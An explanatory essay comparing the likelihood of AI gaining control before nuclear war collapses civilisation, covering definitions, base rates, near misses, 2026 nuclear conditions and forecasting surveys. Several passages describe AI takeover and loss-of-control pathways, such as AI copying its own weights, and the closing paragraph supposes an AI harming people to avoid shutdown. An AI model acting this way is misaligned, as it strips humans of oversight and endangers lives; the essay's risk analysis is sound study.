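# Whether AI Could Gain Power over the World Before War Causes Civilisation to Collapse

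## What would count as AI power, and what would count as collapse

Artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear war are among the threats to civilisation that researchers discuss most often. The fear about AI is that people will lose control of important decisions and resources to machines, either in a sudden seizure of power or gradually. Nuclear war raises the fear that an exchange between major powers would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people and wreck the industry, government and trade on which modern societies depend. Specialists usually study the two dangers separately. Asking which is likely to come first requires comparing them, and the comparison needs clear definitions because "AI gains power" and "civilisation collapses" can each refer to events of very different size.

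### Capability and power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses nearly the same definition and lists several alternatives. One stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another, "transformative AI", is based on economic or social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution rather than on test performance. People disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

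These terms describe what a system can do, which is different from how much power it has. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then organisations use it widely, and later still it measurably changes economies or relations between states. A company could therefore run AGI on its own servers without the system controlling anything outside them. Conversely, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that fairly limited systems can become hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to consequential decisions.

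### A ladder of AI influence

Power over human affairs comes in degrees, and it helps to give the degrees names:

1. **Advice.** People rely on what AI systems tell them but make the decisions themselves.
2. **Delegation.** Institutions let AI systems make decisions, and can take the work back without much trouble.
3. **Reclaimable control.** AI systems control money, infrastructure, weapons or computing power. Humans could still recover these, perhaps at great cost.
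4. **Irreversible control.** Humans can no longer recover them.

A large part of humanity already takes advice from AI; ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for signs that an exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, users asked for romantic messages word by word and seem to have sent them unaltered; in others, they addressed the AI as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. But the paper counts deference as disempowerment only if it leaves people with false beliefs or leads them to judge or act against their own values. The study covers individuals in single chats with one company's product, so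 it is weak evidence about what happens when a ministry or a bank starts to defer to AI.

Delegation by institutions is a bigger step, but it can still be reversed. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, humans who delegate have not lost power as long as they keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. For example, a welfare office that lets an AI system approve claims can drop the system next month if it still employs people who know how to judge a claim, but ten years later it may no longer employ anyone who does.

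Whether AI systems come to control resources depends heavily on what people connect them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of colleagues, breaks this down into the importance of the processes an AI system is involved in, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it has permission to take. An AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to create new computing resources or to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another machine. A customer-service chatbot has no such opportunities. In February 2026 Bengio's group judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control because they could not reliably combine the necessary skills over long periods in real environments, but noted that those skills were improving.

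The group's definition of loss of control covers both reclaimable and irreversible cases. AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" as the critical distinction for planning a response. In practice, nobody could tell on the first day that a loss of control was irreversible. People would find out by trying to take control back and failing.

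Irreversible control could come about through an AI takeover or through gradual disempowerment. In a takeover, AI systems seize control of decisions or resources, and humans can no longer take it back. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) similarly describes AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humans. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step, without any seizure of power, as institutions hand more of their work and decisions to AI because it does them better or more cheaply. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) draws a related distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The end state need not look like a disaster, as Sienicki and Sienicki allow that a permanently disempowered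 humanity might go on living in material prosperity.

Writers disagree on how much of this ladder the phrase "loss of control" covers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews existing definitions and finds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for recovery, whereas several expert statements suggest there would be no clear way back. The playbook's own most severe category, "strict" loss of control, involves human extinction, and it sets disempowerment aside as too uncertain to classify. Two authors who give probabilities for "loss of control" may therefore be estimating quite different events.

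### A ladder of war damage

War needs the same treatment:

1. **Conventional great-power war.** Major powers fight each other without nuclear weapons.
2. **One nuclear detonation.** A nuclear weapon explodes outside a test, whether by order, through a false alarm or by accident.
3. **Nuclear catastrophe.** Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people.
4. **Collapse.** Industrial capacity, government and trade fail so widely that most of the world can no longer make or maintain advanced technology.
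5. **Extinction.** No humans remain.

Fighting at one level of escalation does not have to lead to the next. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other with drones and missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists this among three regional conflicts that year that involved nuclear powers and threatened to escalate. None led to the use of nuclear weapons. Many specialists expect restraint even after a first nuclear strike. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops where 36 experts estimated the probability of each step in several imaginary crises. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop at limited regional use than to go on to strikes against a US state.

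The threshold of 10 million deaths comes from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which reports forecasts of how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than that number within a five-year period before 2045. The median forecast was 5% among 110 nuclear experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. A nuclear catastrophe that passed this threshold would be among the worst events in history, but civilisation would not necessarily collapse. Industrial civilisation survived the Second World War, which killed roughly 80 million people.

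Scholars of past societies define collapse more loosely. Joseph Tainter, quoted in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025), calls it "a rapid and decisive loss of an established level of socio-political complexity". Jared Diamond's definition, given in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018), also counts a drastic fall in population, and requires the decline to cover a considerable area for an extended time. The western Roman Empire meets both definitions but would not meet the one on the ladder above, which is about most of the world and about technology, because the question here is whether anyone could still build and run advanced AI. The ladder's definition does not require collapse to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki use a much stricter term, "irreversible civilizational collapse", for cases in which humanity can never restore a viable future.

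Extinction is a more extreme outcome than collapse. Scouras (2019) argues in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that nuclear war is clearly a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one, even though nuclear winter (cooling and crop failure caused by soot from burning cities) might kill more people than the explosions. Careful surveys treat these outcomes separately. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters separate questions about a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people, nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction.

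### Why the choice of rungs decides the answer

Suppose that by 2035 most governments let AI systems assess taxes, schedule trains and buy military supplies, but officials can take back any of these tasks. In 2040 a nuclear war ends chip-making and orderly government across most of the world. AI gained power five years before civilisation collapsed if delegated tasks count as power, but not if power requires irreversible control.

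Comparing mismatched rungs gives easy but misleading answers. If AI advice is compared with nuclear catastrophe, AI has already come first. If irreversible AI control is compared with a conventional great-power war, war looks much more likely to come first. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a median 10% chance that the United States and China would fight before 2030, with more than 500 deaths in a year. The useful comparison is between AI control of major resources, whether or not people could take it back, and collapse. But many war forecasts stop at nuclear catastrophe, and treating them as forecasts of collapse makes war look more likely to come first than it is.

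Even with the rungs settled, "which comes first?" needs a final date and has more than two answers. By 2045, for example, AI systems may have gained control of major resources while industrial civilisation still stands, war may have caused collapse first, or neither may have happened. Talk of a race obscures this third possibility. One event may also cause the other, as when a government attacks a rival that is about to pull ahead in AI, or when a government at war hands its weapons and factories to AI systems. These cases still have an order, so they overlap with the first two outcomes, but they deserve separate attention because they mean the two dangers can't be treated as independent. Collapse also might not rule out AI power permanently, since survivors might eventually rebuild the industry that AI requires.

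### Annual rates

Forecasts of these events cover different periods, so comparing raw percentages can mislead. An annual rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before, puts them on one scale. If an event has a 5% chance of happening within 20 years, it has a 95% chance of not happening in that time. Assuming the same rate *r* every year, (1 − *r*)²⁰ = 0.95, so *r* = 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26% a year. Dividing 5% by 20 gives 0.25%, which is close enough here, but the error grows with the probability. The median expert forecast of a nuclear attack in a 2005 survey was 20% over ten years, which is 2.2% a year, while simple division gives 2%.

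The survey by Williams and colleagues shows why the conversion to annual rates matters. Their median expert gave a deliberate nuclear detonation a 1% chance before 2030, an inadvertent one 1.3% and an accidental one 1%. Each figure is lower than the 5% for nuclear catastrophe because the detonation questions covered less than six years and the catastrophe question about twenty. Adding the three medians (a crude step) gives roughly 0.6% a year for some kind of detonation, against about 0.25% for catastrophe. Detonation should have the higher rate, since a catastrophe requires at least one detonation.

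The chance that AI systems take control in a given year presumably rises as they become more capable and institutions depend on them more. A constant rate is therefore a poor assumption for AI, though it is tolerable for war when nothing better is available.

### Deterrence, and two kinds of forecast

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. When it works, it does so because a leader considering an attack expects to lose more from the retaliation than the attack could gain. The threat is credible only if the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability, and states secure it by, for instance, hiding missiles on submarines. When two rivals both have it, neither can disarm the other by striking first. When one of them doubts that its forces would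 survive, it has a reason to use them early, and some participants in the Carnegie Endowment workshops named that fear as a possible motive for attacking the United States. Deterrence also does little to prevent an accidental launch. Experts disagree about how reliable deterrence is. Williams and colleagues gave their experts three views to choose from, and each had supporters: that deterrence is inherently fragile, that it is robust given clear communication and tight command, and that it is workable in principle but unsafe with present systems.

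Forecasters of AI progress can extend a trend, whereas forecasters of nuclear war have to estimate the chance of a rare event. Sarma and colleagues cite investment, growth in computing power, and the regular improvement of models as developers train them with more computation. The trend could stall, as AI research has stalled before, but forecasters would see this fairly soon in new measurements. States have used nuclear weapons in only one conflict in eighty years, and only a handful of later crises came close to nuclear use, so forecasters have no track record that would show whose estimates to believe. For one imaginary crisis between the United States and China, the Carnegie Endowment participants' estimates of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis occurred once every second, the expected wait for such a war would be about eleven seconds on one participant's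 estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe on another's. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, its closest setting ever, but the setting expresses a board's concern about nuclear weapons, climate, biology and AI together and does not correspond to an annual rate of nuclear war.

The contrast is weaker at the highest levels of AI power. Forecasters can extend trends in what AI systems can do, and perhaps in how fast people adopt them. But irreversible control has no trend to extend and no past cases to count, so forecasters have even less evidence about it than about nuclear war.

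## What the historical record says about the chance of nuclear war

No state has attacked another with a nuclear weapon since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The 81 years without a nuclear attack, from 1946 to 2026, make some estimates of the danger hard to believe, but they are compatible with rates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Counting the years

The simplest base rate is the number of wars with nuclear use divided by the number of years. One such war in the 82 calendar years from 1945 to 2026 gives 1/82, or 1.2% a year. But that war is a poor guide to the present. As the Carnegie Endowment points out, Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, so the United States could not have coerced it by threatening to use them. Japan also had no means of retaliating in kind. Leaving out 1945 for these reasons gives no attacks in 81 years and an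 estimated rate of zero, which is too low because events without precedent do sometimes happen.

Laplace's rule of succession deals with this problem. If an event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no attacks in 81 years, that is 1/83, again about 1.2% a year. The rule is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without. It follows from assuming that every annual rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before looking at the record. This assumption is pessimistic, since in January 1946 it would have given a 50% chance of a nuclear attack within the year. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds half an imaginary year of each kind and gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%, so changing only the starting assumption can halve the estimate.

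It helps to turn the calculation round and ask how likely 81 quiet years would have been at various constant rates:

| Annual rate of nuclear attack | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

If the rate has averaged 5% a year, humanity has been very lucky. The record is only weak evidence for choosing between 0.1% and 1%, because so many years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely at the lower rate. On Laplace's own assumption, there is a 90% probability that the true rate lies between 0.06% and 3.6% a year. Even low rates matter over time, as Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* about an annual chance of one in a thousand, which comes to nearly 10% over a century.

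All these figures are for a single nuclear attack, which is far short of collapse. There are no historical cases from which to estimate how often an attack on a nuclear-armed state or its ally would escalate into a catastrophe with 10 million deaths. If, for illustration, one attack in five did, Laplace's 1.2% would imply about a 0.24% chance of nuclear catastrophe each year, and the chance of collapse would be lower still.

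### A record kept by survivors

The historical record may make the danger of nuclear war look smaller than it was because of survivorship bias. If a nuclear war in 1962 had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the record. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats this bias as negligible in data on wars before 1960, since no conflict was then likely to affect all of humanity, but as a greater concern afterwards because of nuclear weapons.

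The size of the bias depends on how many people a nuclear war would kill. Suppose there were 100 copies of the world in 1945, and half of them had a nuclear war by 2026. If every war killed everyone, all the surviving historians would see a record with no nuclear war, and they could learn nothing from it about the rate. If each war killed half the population, the 50 worlds that had one would keep only half their people, so two-thirds of everyone alive would see a record with no nuclear war, even though only half of the worlds had avoided one. If each war killed 1%, the distortion would almost disappear.

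Philosophers disagree about whether to count observers in this way. If we do, the clean record is weak evidence about wars that would cause extinction and fairly good evidence about limited nuclear attacks. The strength of the evidence about collapse is somewhere in between, because a collapse would leave many survivors but fewer people with time to study the record.

### Near misses

Studying near misses partly avoids the bias, because people survive them and write them down. Multiplying the number of near misses per year by the chance that each would have led to war gives an estimate of the yearly risk. That chance is harder to estimate than the number of near misses.

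In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade while his advisers argued over whether to bomb the sites or invade the island. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 aircraft over Cuba. The same day, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By most accounts the captain considered firing it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey. Bunn cites Kennedy's own guess that the chance of nuclear war had been one in three.

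In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Max Tegmark's *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) says that without Arkhipov and Petrov, a global nuclear war might already have happened. That is possible, but Petrov had no authority to launch anything. For war to follow, his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and decide within minutes to act on it.

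Six weeks later NATO held an exercise, Able Archer 83, in which its commanders practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on higher alert. A US intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the Soviet fear of an attack had probably been real, but several historians have since doubted that any Soviet leader expected one. Specialists still disagree about whether this was a near miss.

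*Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reports 1,152 false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. In an earlier case, in October 1960, American warning systems reported an attack with 99.9% certainty after a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon. In November 1979 an operator mistakenly fed a tape simulating a nuclear attack into the live system. The large number of false alarms is somewhat reassuring, because if each of the 1,152 had carried even a 1% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war over those eight years would have been about 1 in 100,000. Almost all of them must have been much less dangerous than that, presumably because operators checked other sensors and found nothing.

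In autumn 2022, as Russian forces lost ground in Ukraine, US intelligence agencies estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if a particular event occurred. According to Bunn, that event was a Ukrainian counteroffensive that threatened Crimea. The journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie Endowment quotes, reported that it was the encirclement of Russian troops in Kherson. The Russians retreated from Kherson across the Dnipro river before Ukraine could surround them, and Ukraine never came close to retaking Crimea, so neither condition was met. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes forecasts from two groups, which put the overall chance of a Russian nuclear detonation in Ukraine within twelve months at 5% and 16%. Those forecasts are consistent with the intelligence estimate if the triggering event had between about a one in ten and a one in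 three chance of happening.

The estimate also led President Biden's administration to begin a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against nuclear use, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that fear of such use made Washington more reluctant to supply Ukraine with long-range weapons. A forecast that makes leaders more careful may lower the risk, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the forecast was right.

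The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 followed a terrorist attack in India and lasted 88 hours, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Bunn describes it as the first large-scale exchange of air combat, missiles and drones between nuclear-armed states. According to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), India struck air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, although both sides also took steps to avoid escalation. Strikes on such bases are dangerous even when the attacker is not trying to destroy nuclear weapons, because the defender may conclude that it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent.

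Adding Kennedy's one in three for Cuba to the forecasters' 5% to 16% for Ukraine, and dividing by 81 years, gives an annual chance of nuclear war of 0.5% to 0.6%. If the Berlin crisis of 1961, the events of 1983, the clashes in South Asia and any incidents that remain secret together added the same amount of danger, the rate is about 1% a year. That is close to the figure from Laplace's rule, but the agreement is weak evidence because most of the estimate depends on one remark by Kennedy. If the real chance of war over Cuba was one in fifty, Cuba and the lower Ukraine forecast together contribute less than 0.1% a year.

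By definition, no near miss led to nuclear war, so the last safeguard appears never to fail. Some people conclude that the system is sturdy because officers like Petrov stop false alarms, while others conclude that avoiding war that night depended on one man's judgement. The same evidence supports both readings, and much of the disagreement about nuclear risk comes from which one people accept.

### Whether major war has become rarer

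Because there are so few nuclear cases, one approach is to look at war in general. If large wars have become rarer since 1945, nuclear war should be less likely too, because it would probably grow out of a large war. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence has been falling for centuries and that the "long peace" among the major powers since 1945 is part of this decline. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed, arguing that wars that do start are as likely as ever to become very large.

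Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the long peace could be luck. He used a standard list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Clauset simulated alternative histories with no underlying change in war, keeping the real start dates and drawing each war's size at random from the sizes in the record. In 62% of these histories, there was a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars, like the one after 1940.

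Such calm periods are common because the sizes of wars follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme cases are rare but much less rare than in, say, human height. Clauset estimates that wars above a given number of battle deaths are only about 3.4 times as frequent as wars above ten times that number. A long run of modest wars is therefore little help in predicting when the next enormous one will come. Clauset calculated that the pattern since 1945 would have to continue for about another hundred years before it was statistically significant evidence of change. He also found that, if nothing has changed, a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War should occur about once in 161 years, a chance of roughly 0.6% a year. Such a war would almost certainly involve nuclear-armed states today, so this figure is a rough check on the danger that does not rely on counting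 the years without nuclear war. It does assume that nuclear deterrence has not changed the frequency of very large wars, which is disputed.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, similarly concluded from a much longer record, 565 conflicts over two thousand years, that the data neither support nor exclude a structural change in violence. Conflicts with more than 5 million casualties came about 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one is not unusual. If they arrive at random, the chance of a gap that long is a little over 50%. Cirillo and Taleb also argued that the historical average understates how deadly wars can be, because the worst possible war has not happened yet. They fitted a curve to the largest conflicts and capped casualties at the population of the world. For most of the thresholds they tried, the resulting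 average was about twice the historical one.

Much of the disagreement with Pinker is about whether to divide war deaths by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no decline in the raw sizes of wars between 1816 and 2007, but does find one after dividing by population. Clauset objects that this division assumes wars naturally grow in proportion to population, for which he sees little evidence. Because population has risen so fast, dividing by it produces an apparent decline almost automatically. However, Pinker's per-capita measure tracks the risk to an average person, and it is arguably the better guide to collapse, since losing 70 million people does more damage to a world of 2 billion than to one of 8 billion. Absolute numbers are more relevant to the chance that a nuclear war starts at all.

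Critics also object to how the long peace is defined. The survey article *Forecasting* (2020) argues that 1945 looks like a turning point because people chose it after seeing what followed, like the Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the holes. The article adds that the peace was mainly in Western Europe and North America, and that earlier regional peaces, such as the Roman one, ended.

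So statistics alone cannot show that the danger of major war has fallen, but neither Clauset nor Cirillo and Taleb show that it has not. Clauset's data cover only 95 wars, too few to reveal a moderate improvement, so his results rule out only a dramatic one. He also accepts that there is substantial evidence that mechanisms such as alliances and trade promote peace. His data stop in 2003, before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which easily passes his threshold for a large war. Many strategists expect nuclear weapons to make great-power war less frequent but far more destructive. Data of this kind would reveal the lower frequency only slowly, and the greater destruction only after such a war had happened.

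### Conditions in late 2026

A base rate drawn from eight decades may understate the current risk, because several of the usual signs suggest that 2026 is more dangerous than the average year. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads faster than states are adding new ones. SIPRI expects additions to outpace dismantlement in the coming years.

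SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, warned in AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* that states are taking warheads out of storage and putting them on delivery systems. A warhead on an alert missile can be launched within minutes, without the preparation a stored one needs, which leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), however, puts the increase at only around 100 deployed warheads in a year. It attributes this mainly to a reassessment of Russian deployments together with new Chinese and Indian ones, so part of the rise is a better count of weapons that may already have been in place. China's arsenal did grow, from about 600 to about 620 warheads during 2025, and China may now keep up to 34 of them deployed, although it has traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles.

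These counts will become harder to make. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, ending the official declarations that outside analysts relied on. Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides negotiated a successor. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that President Trump rejected the offer and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. No negotiations followed. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

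The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for 80 minutes. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, calls the result "woefully insufficient". It notes that the same three governments, with Britain and France, signed a stronger statement in 2022, and that a five-power dialogue has run since 2010 without tangible results. Still, there was very little contact on these subjects in 2025, so even a weak dialogue is a small improvement.

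Nuclear-armed states are fighting at least two wars. Russia's war in Ukraine is approaching the end of its fifth year. The director of the CIA said in early December that Putin had in effect promised victory this winter and might have to consider diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive failed (Culverwell, 2026, *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*). European, Ukrainian and American officials were by then preparing for peace talks (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). Russia has also fired Oreshnik missiles at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026. The Oreshnik can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and the people it is fired at cannot be sure which until it lands.

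The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes a June memorandum meant to end the war, stalled talks since then, and continuing exchanges of fire, less intense than in the first weeks. AP's *US restores blockade on Iran after its attacks on ships* (2026) reports that the United States reimposed its naval blockade in July after Iranian attacks on shipping. The blockade was still in force in December. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so this war lacks the danger of mutual nuclear escalation present in the Ukraine and South Asian conflicts. The main nuclear risk is that Iran will build weapons in the longer term. It still has enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs, and Bunn guesses that the wars of 2025 and 2026 have made it more likely to have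 nuclear weapons in ten years' time.

How much these conditions should raise the estimate is a matter of judgement. The 81 years without a nuclear attack already include comparable periods. No treaty limited the two largest arsenals before 1972, and nuclear-armed states fought long wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Doubling Laplace's figure to 2.4% a year seems defensible while the present tensions last. Recent experience is too short to rule out even a much larger increase. If the annual rate had jumped tenfold to 12% when Russia invaded Ukraine, the chance of getting through the five years from 2022 to 2026 without a nuclear attack would still have been 53%.

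### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known summary of these dangers is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published since 1947. Midnight stands for a man-made global catastrophe, and the Bulletin's Science and Security Board decides each year how close the hands should be to it. On 27 January 2026 the board moved them from 89 seconds before midnight to 85. The nuclear reasons it gave included the fighting in Ukraine, South Asia and Iran, the growth of China's arsenal, American plans for missile defence, and the near absence of talks on strategic stability among nuclear adversaries.

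The Clock's setting is not a probability, because it does not refer to a defined event or period, and no scale converts its seconds into risk. The board set the Clock four seconds closer to midnight in 2026 than in 2025, which means it was more worried, but the change does not show how much more. Nor does the setting imply that the danger is five times greater than when the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight.

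The Doomsday Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight in October 1962. The Cuban crisis ended before the board could respond to it, and the board next moved the hands in 1963, back to twelve minutes, after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests. The Clock does not measure the probability of nuclear war, since its settings would then imply that the week in which Kennedy put the odds at one in three was much safer than 2026.

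## What forecasters say about nuclear war and AI catastrophe

Several research groups have asked people to estimate the probability of nuclear or AI catastrophe, which nobody can work out from the Doomsday Clock. In the one large study that compared the two dangers, participants thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause mass death by 2030, but AI was more likely to wipe out humanity by 2100. They disagreed widely about the size of both risks. Hardly anyone has asked forecasters which disaster would come first.

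### The chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045

In the most thorough study of nuclear war alone, a 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. They emailed 514 specialists and accepted only people with at least five years' work related to nuclear policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The experts and superforecasters answered one round of questions about how a catastrophe might start and another about policies that might prevent it. The median participant spent nine hours on the survey and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. Among 401 members of the public who took a shorter version, the median estimate was 10%.

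Individual estimates varied widely around these medians. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, or about 0.05% to 1% a year. Experts with high estimates pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decay of arms control. Those with low estimates cited deterrence and the absence of nuclear war since 1945. Some added that killing 10 million people would take an extensive nuclear exchange aimed at major cities, which they thought unlikely.

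Williams and colleagues also asked which adversaries would be the main cause if a catastrophe happened. Russia and NATO came first on average, but no pair dominated. The median expert gave Russia and NATO a 20% to 25% share of the risk, the Korean Peninsula 20% to 28%, India and Pakistan 15%, and China and the United States 10% to 15%. The higher figure in each range comes from experts who had chosen that conflict as their speciality.

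Participants then estimated how likely various events were before 2030, and how much each event would change their forecast of catastrophe by 2045. The median experts answered as follows, with "fight" meaning more than 500 deaths in a calendar year:

| Event before 2030 | Chance of the event | Effect on the risk of nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and the United States fight | 5% | 3.1 times as high |
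| Russia fights another NATO member | 10% | 3 times as high |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 times as high |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 times as high |
| India and Pakistan fight | 20% | 1.4 times as high |

The experts' answers are not entirely consistent. If an invasion of Taiwan has a 25% chance and makes catastrophe 2.3 times as likely, then more than half of the total risk (0.25 × 2.3 = 58%) lies in futures where China invades. Yet the experts expected China and the United States to be the main cause of a catastrophe only 10% to 15% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because only 36 of the 110 experts estimated the effect of an invasion, and because people who imagine an invasion probably imagine a more violent world in general. Williams and colleagues also had to discard at least one answer from 50 of the 151 participants because it contradicted the person's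 other answers or written reasoning.

An accidental nuclear explosion would not have changed the median forecast. About half the experts would have raised their estimate, but roughly 15% of participants would have lowered it because they thought the shock would push governments to make their arsenals safer.

In October 2025, researchers at a Harvard Kennedy School seminar discussed a later article based on the same survey. The article reports the same medians, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. Because the article reanalyses answers from 2024, it does not show whether the experts have become more worried since then.

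### Both dangers on one scale

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more useful for comparing nuclear war with AI, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked about both dangers using the same thresholds. One question was whether each would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is about 800 million people, or 80 times the threshold in the 2024 survey. The other was whether each would reduce the population below 5,000, which the institute counted as extinction. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then argued about them in teams and revised them. The medians at the end were:

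| Outcome | AI, according to superforecasters | Nuclear, according to superforecasters | AI, according to AI experts | Nuclear, according to nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity killed by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 1% |
| Over 10% killed by 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Over 10% killed by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
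| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 3% | 0.55% |

Only the superforecasters' columns show one group judging both dangers. The expert columns compare the views of about 30 AI specialists with those of 13 nuclear specialists, and each group may be inclined to take its own subject seriously. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were 50 times as likely as AI to cause mass death by 2030, but less than twice as likely by 2100. The AI specialists' estimate starts below the nuclear specialists' but is higher by 2050. Between 2030 and 2050, the specialists' answers imply annual risks of about 0.24% from AI and 0.12% from nuclear weapons.

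In forecasts for 2050 onwards, both groups rated AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Participants noted that a nuclear war would probably spare much of the Southern Hemisphere and remote places such as the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands, whereas an AI system might have reasons to harm everyone, for example to prevent people from shutting it down or to take resources they need to live. Sceptics replied that killing millions of people in remote areas would take so much effort that an AI system would have little incentive to do it.

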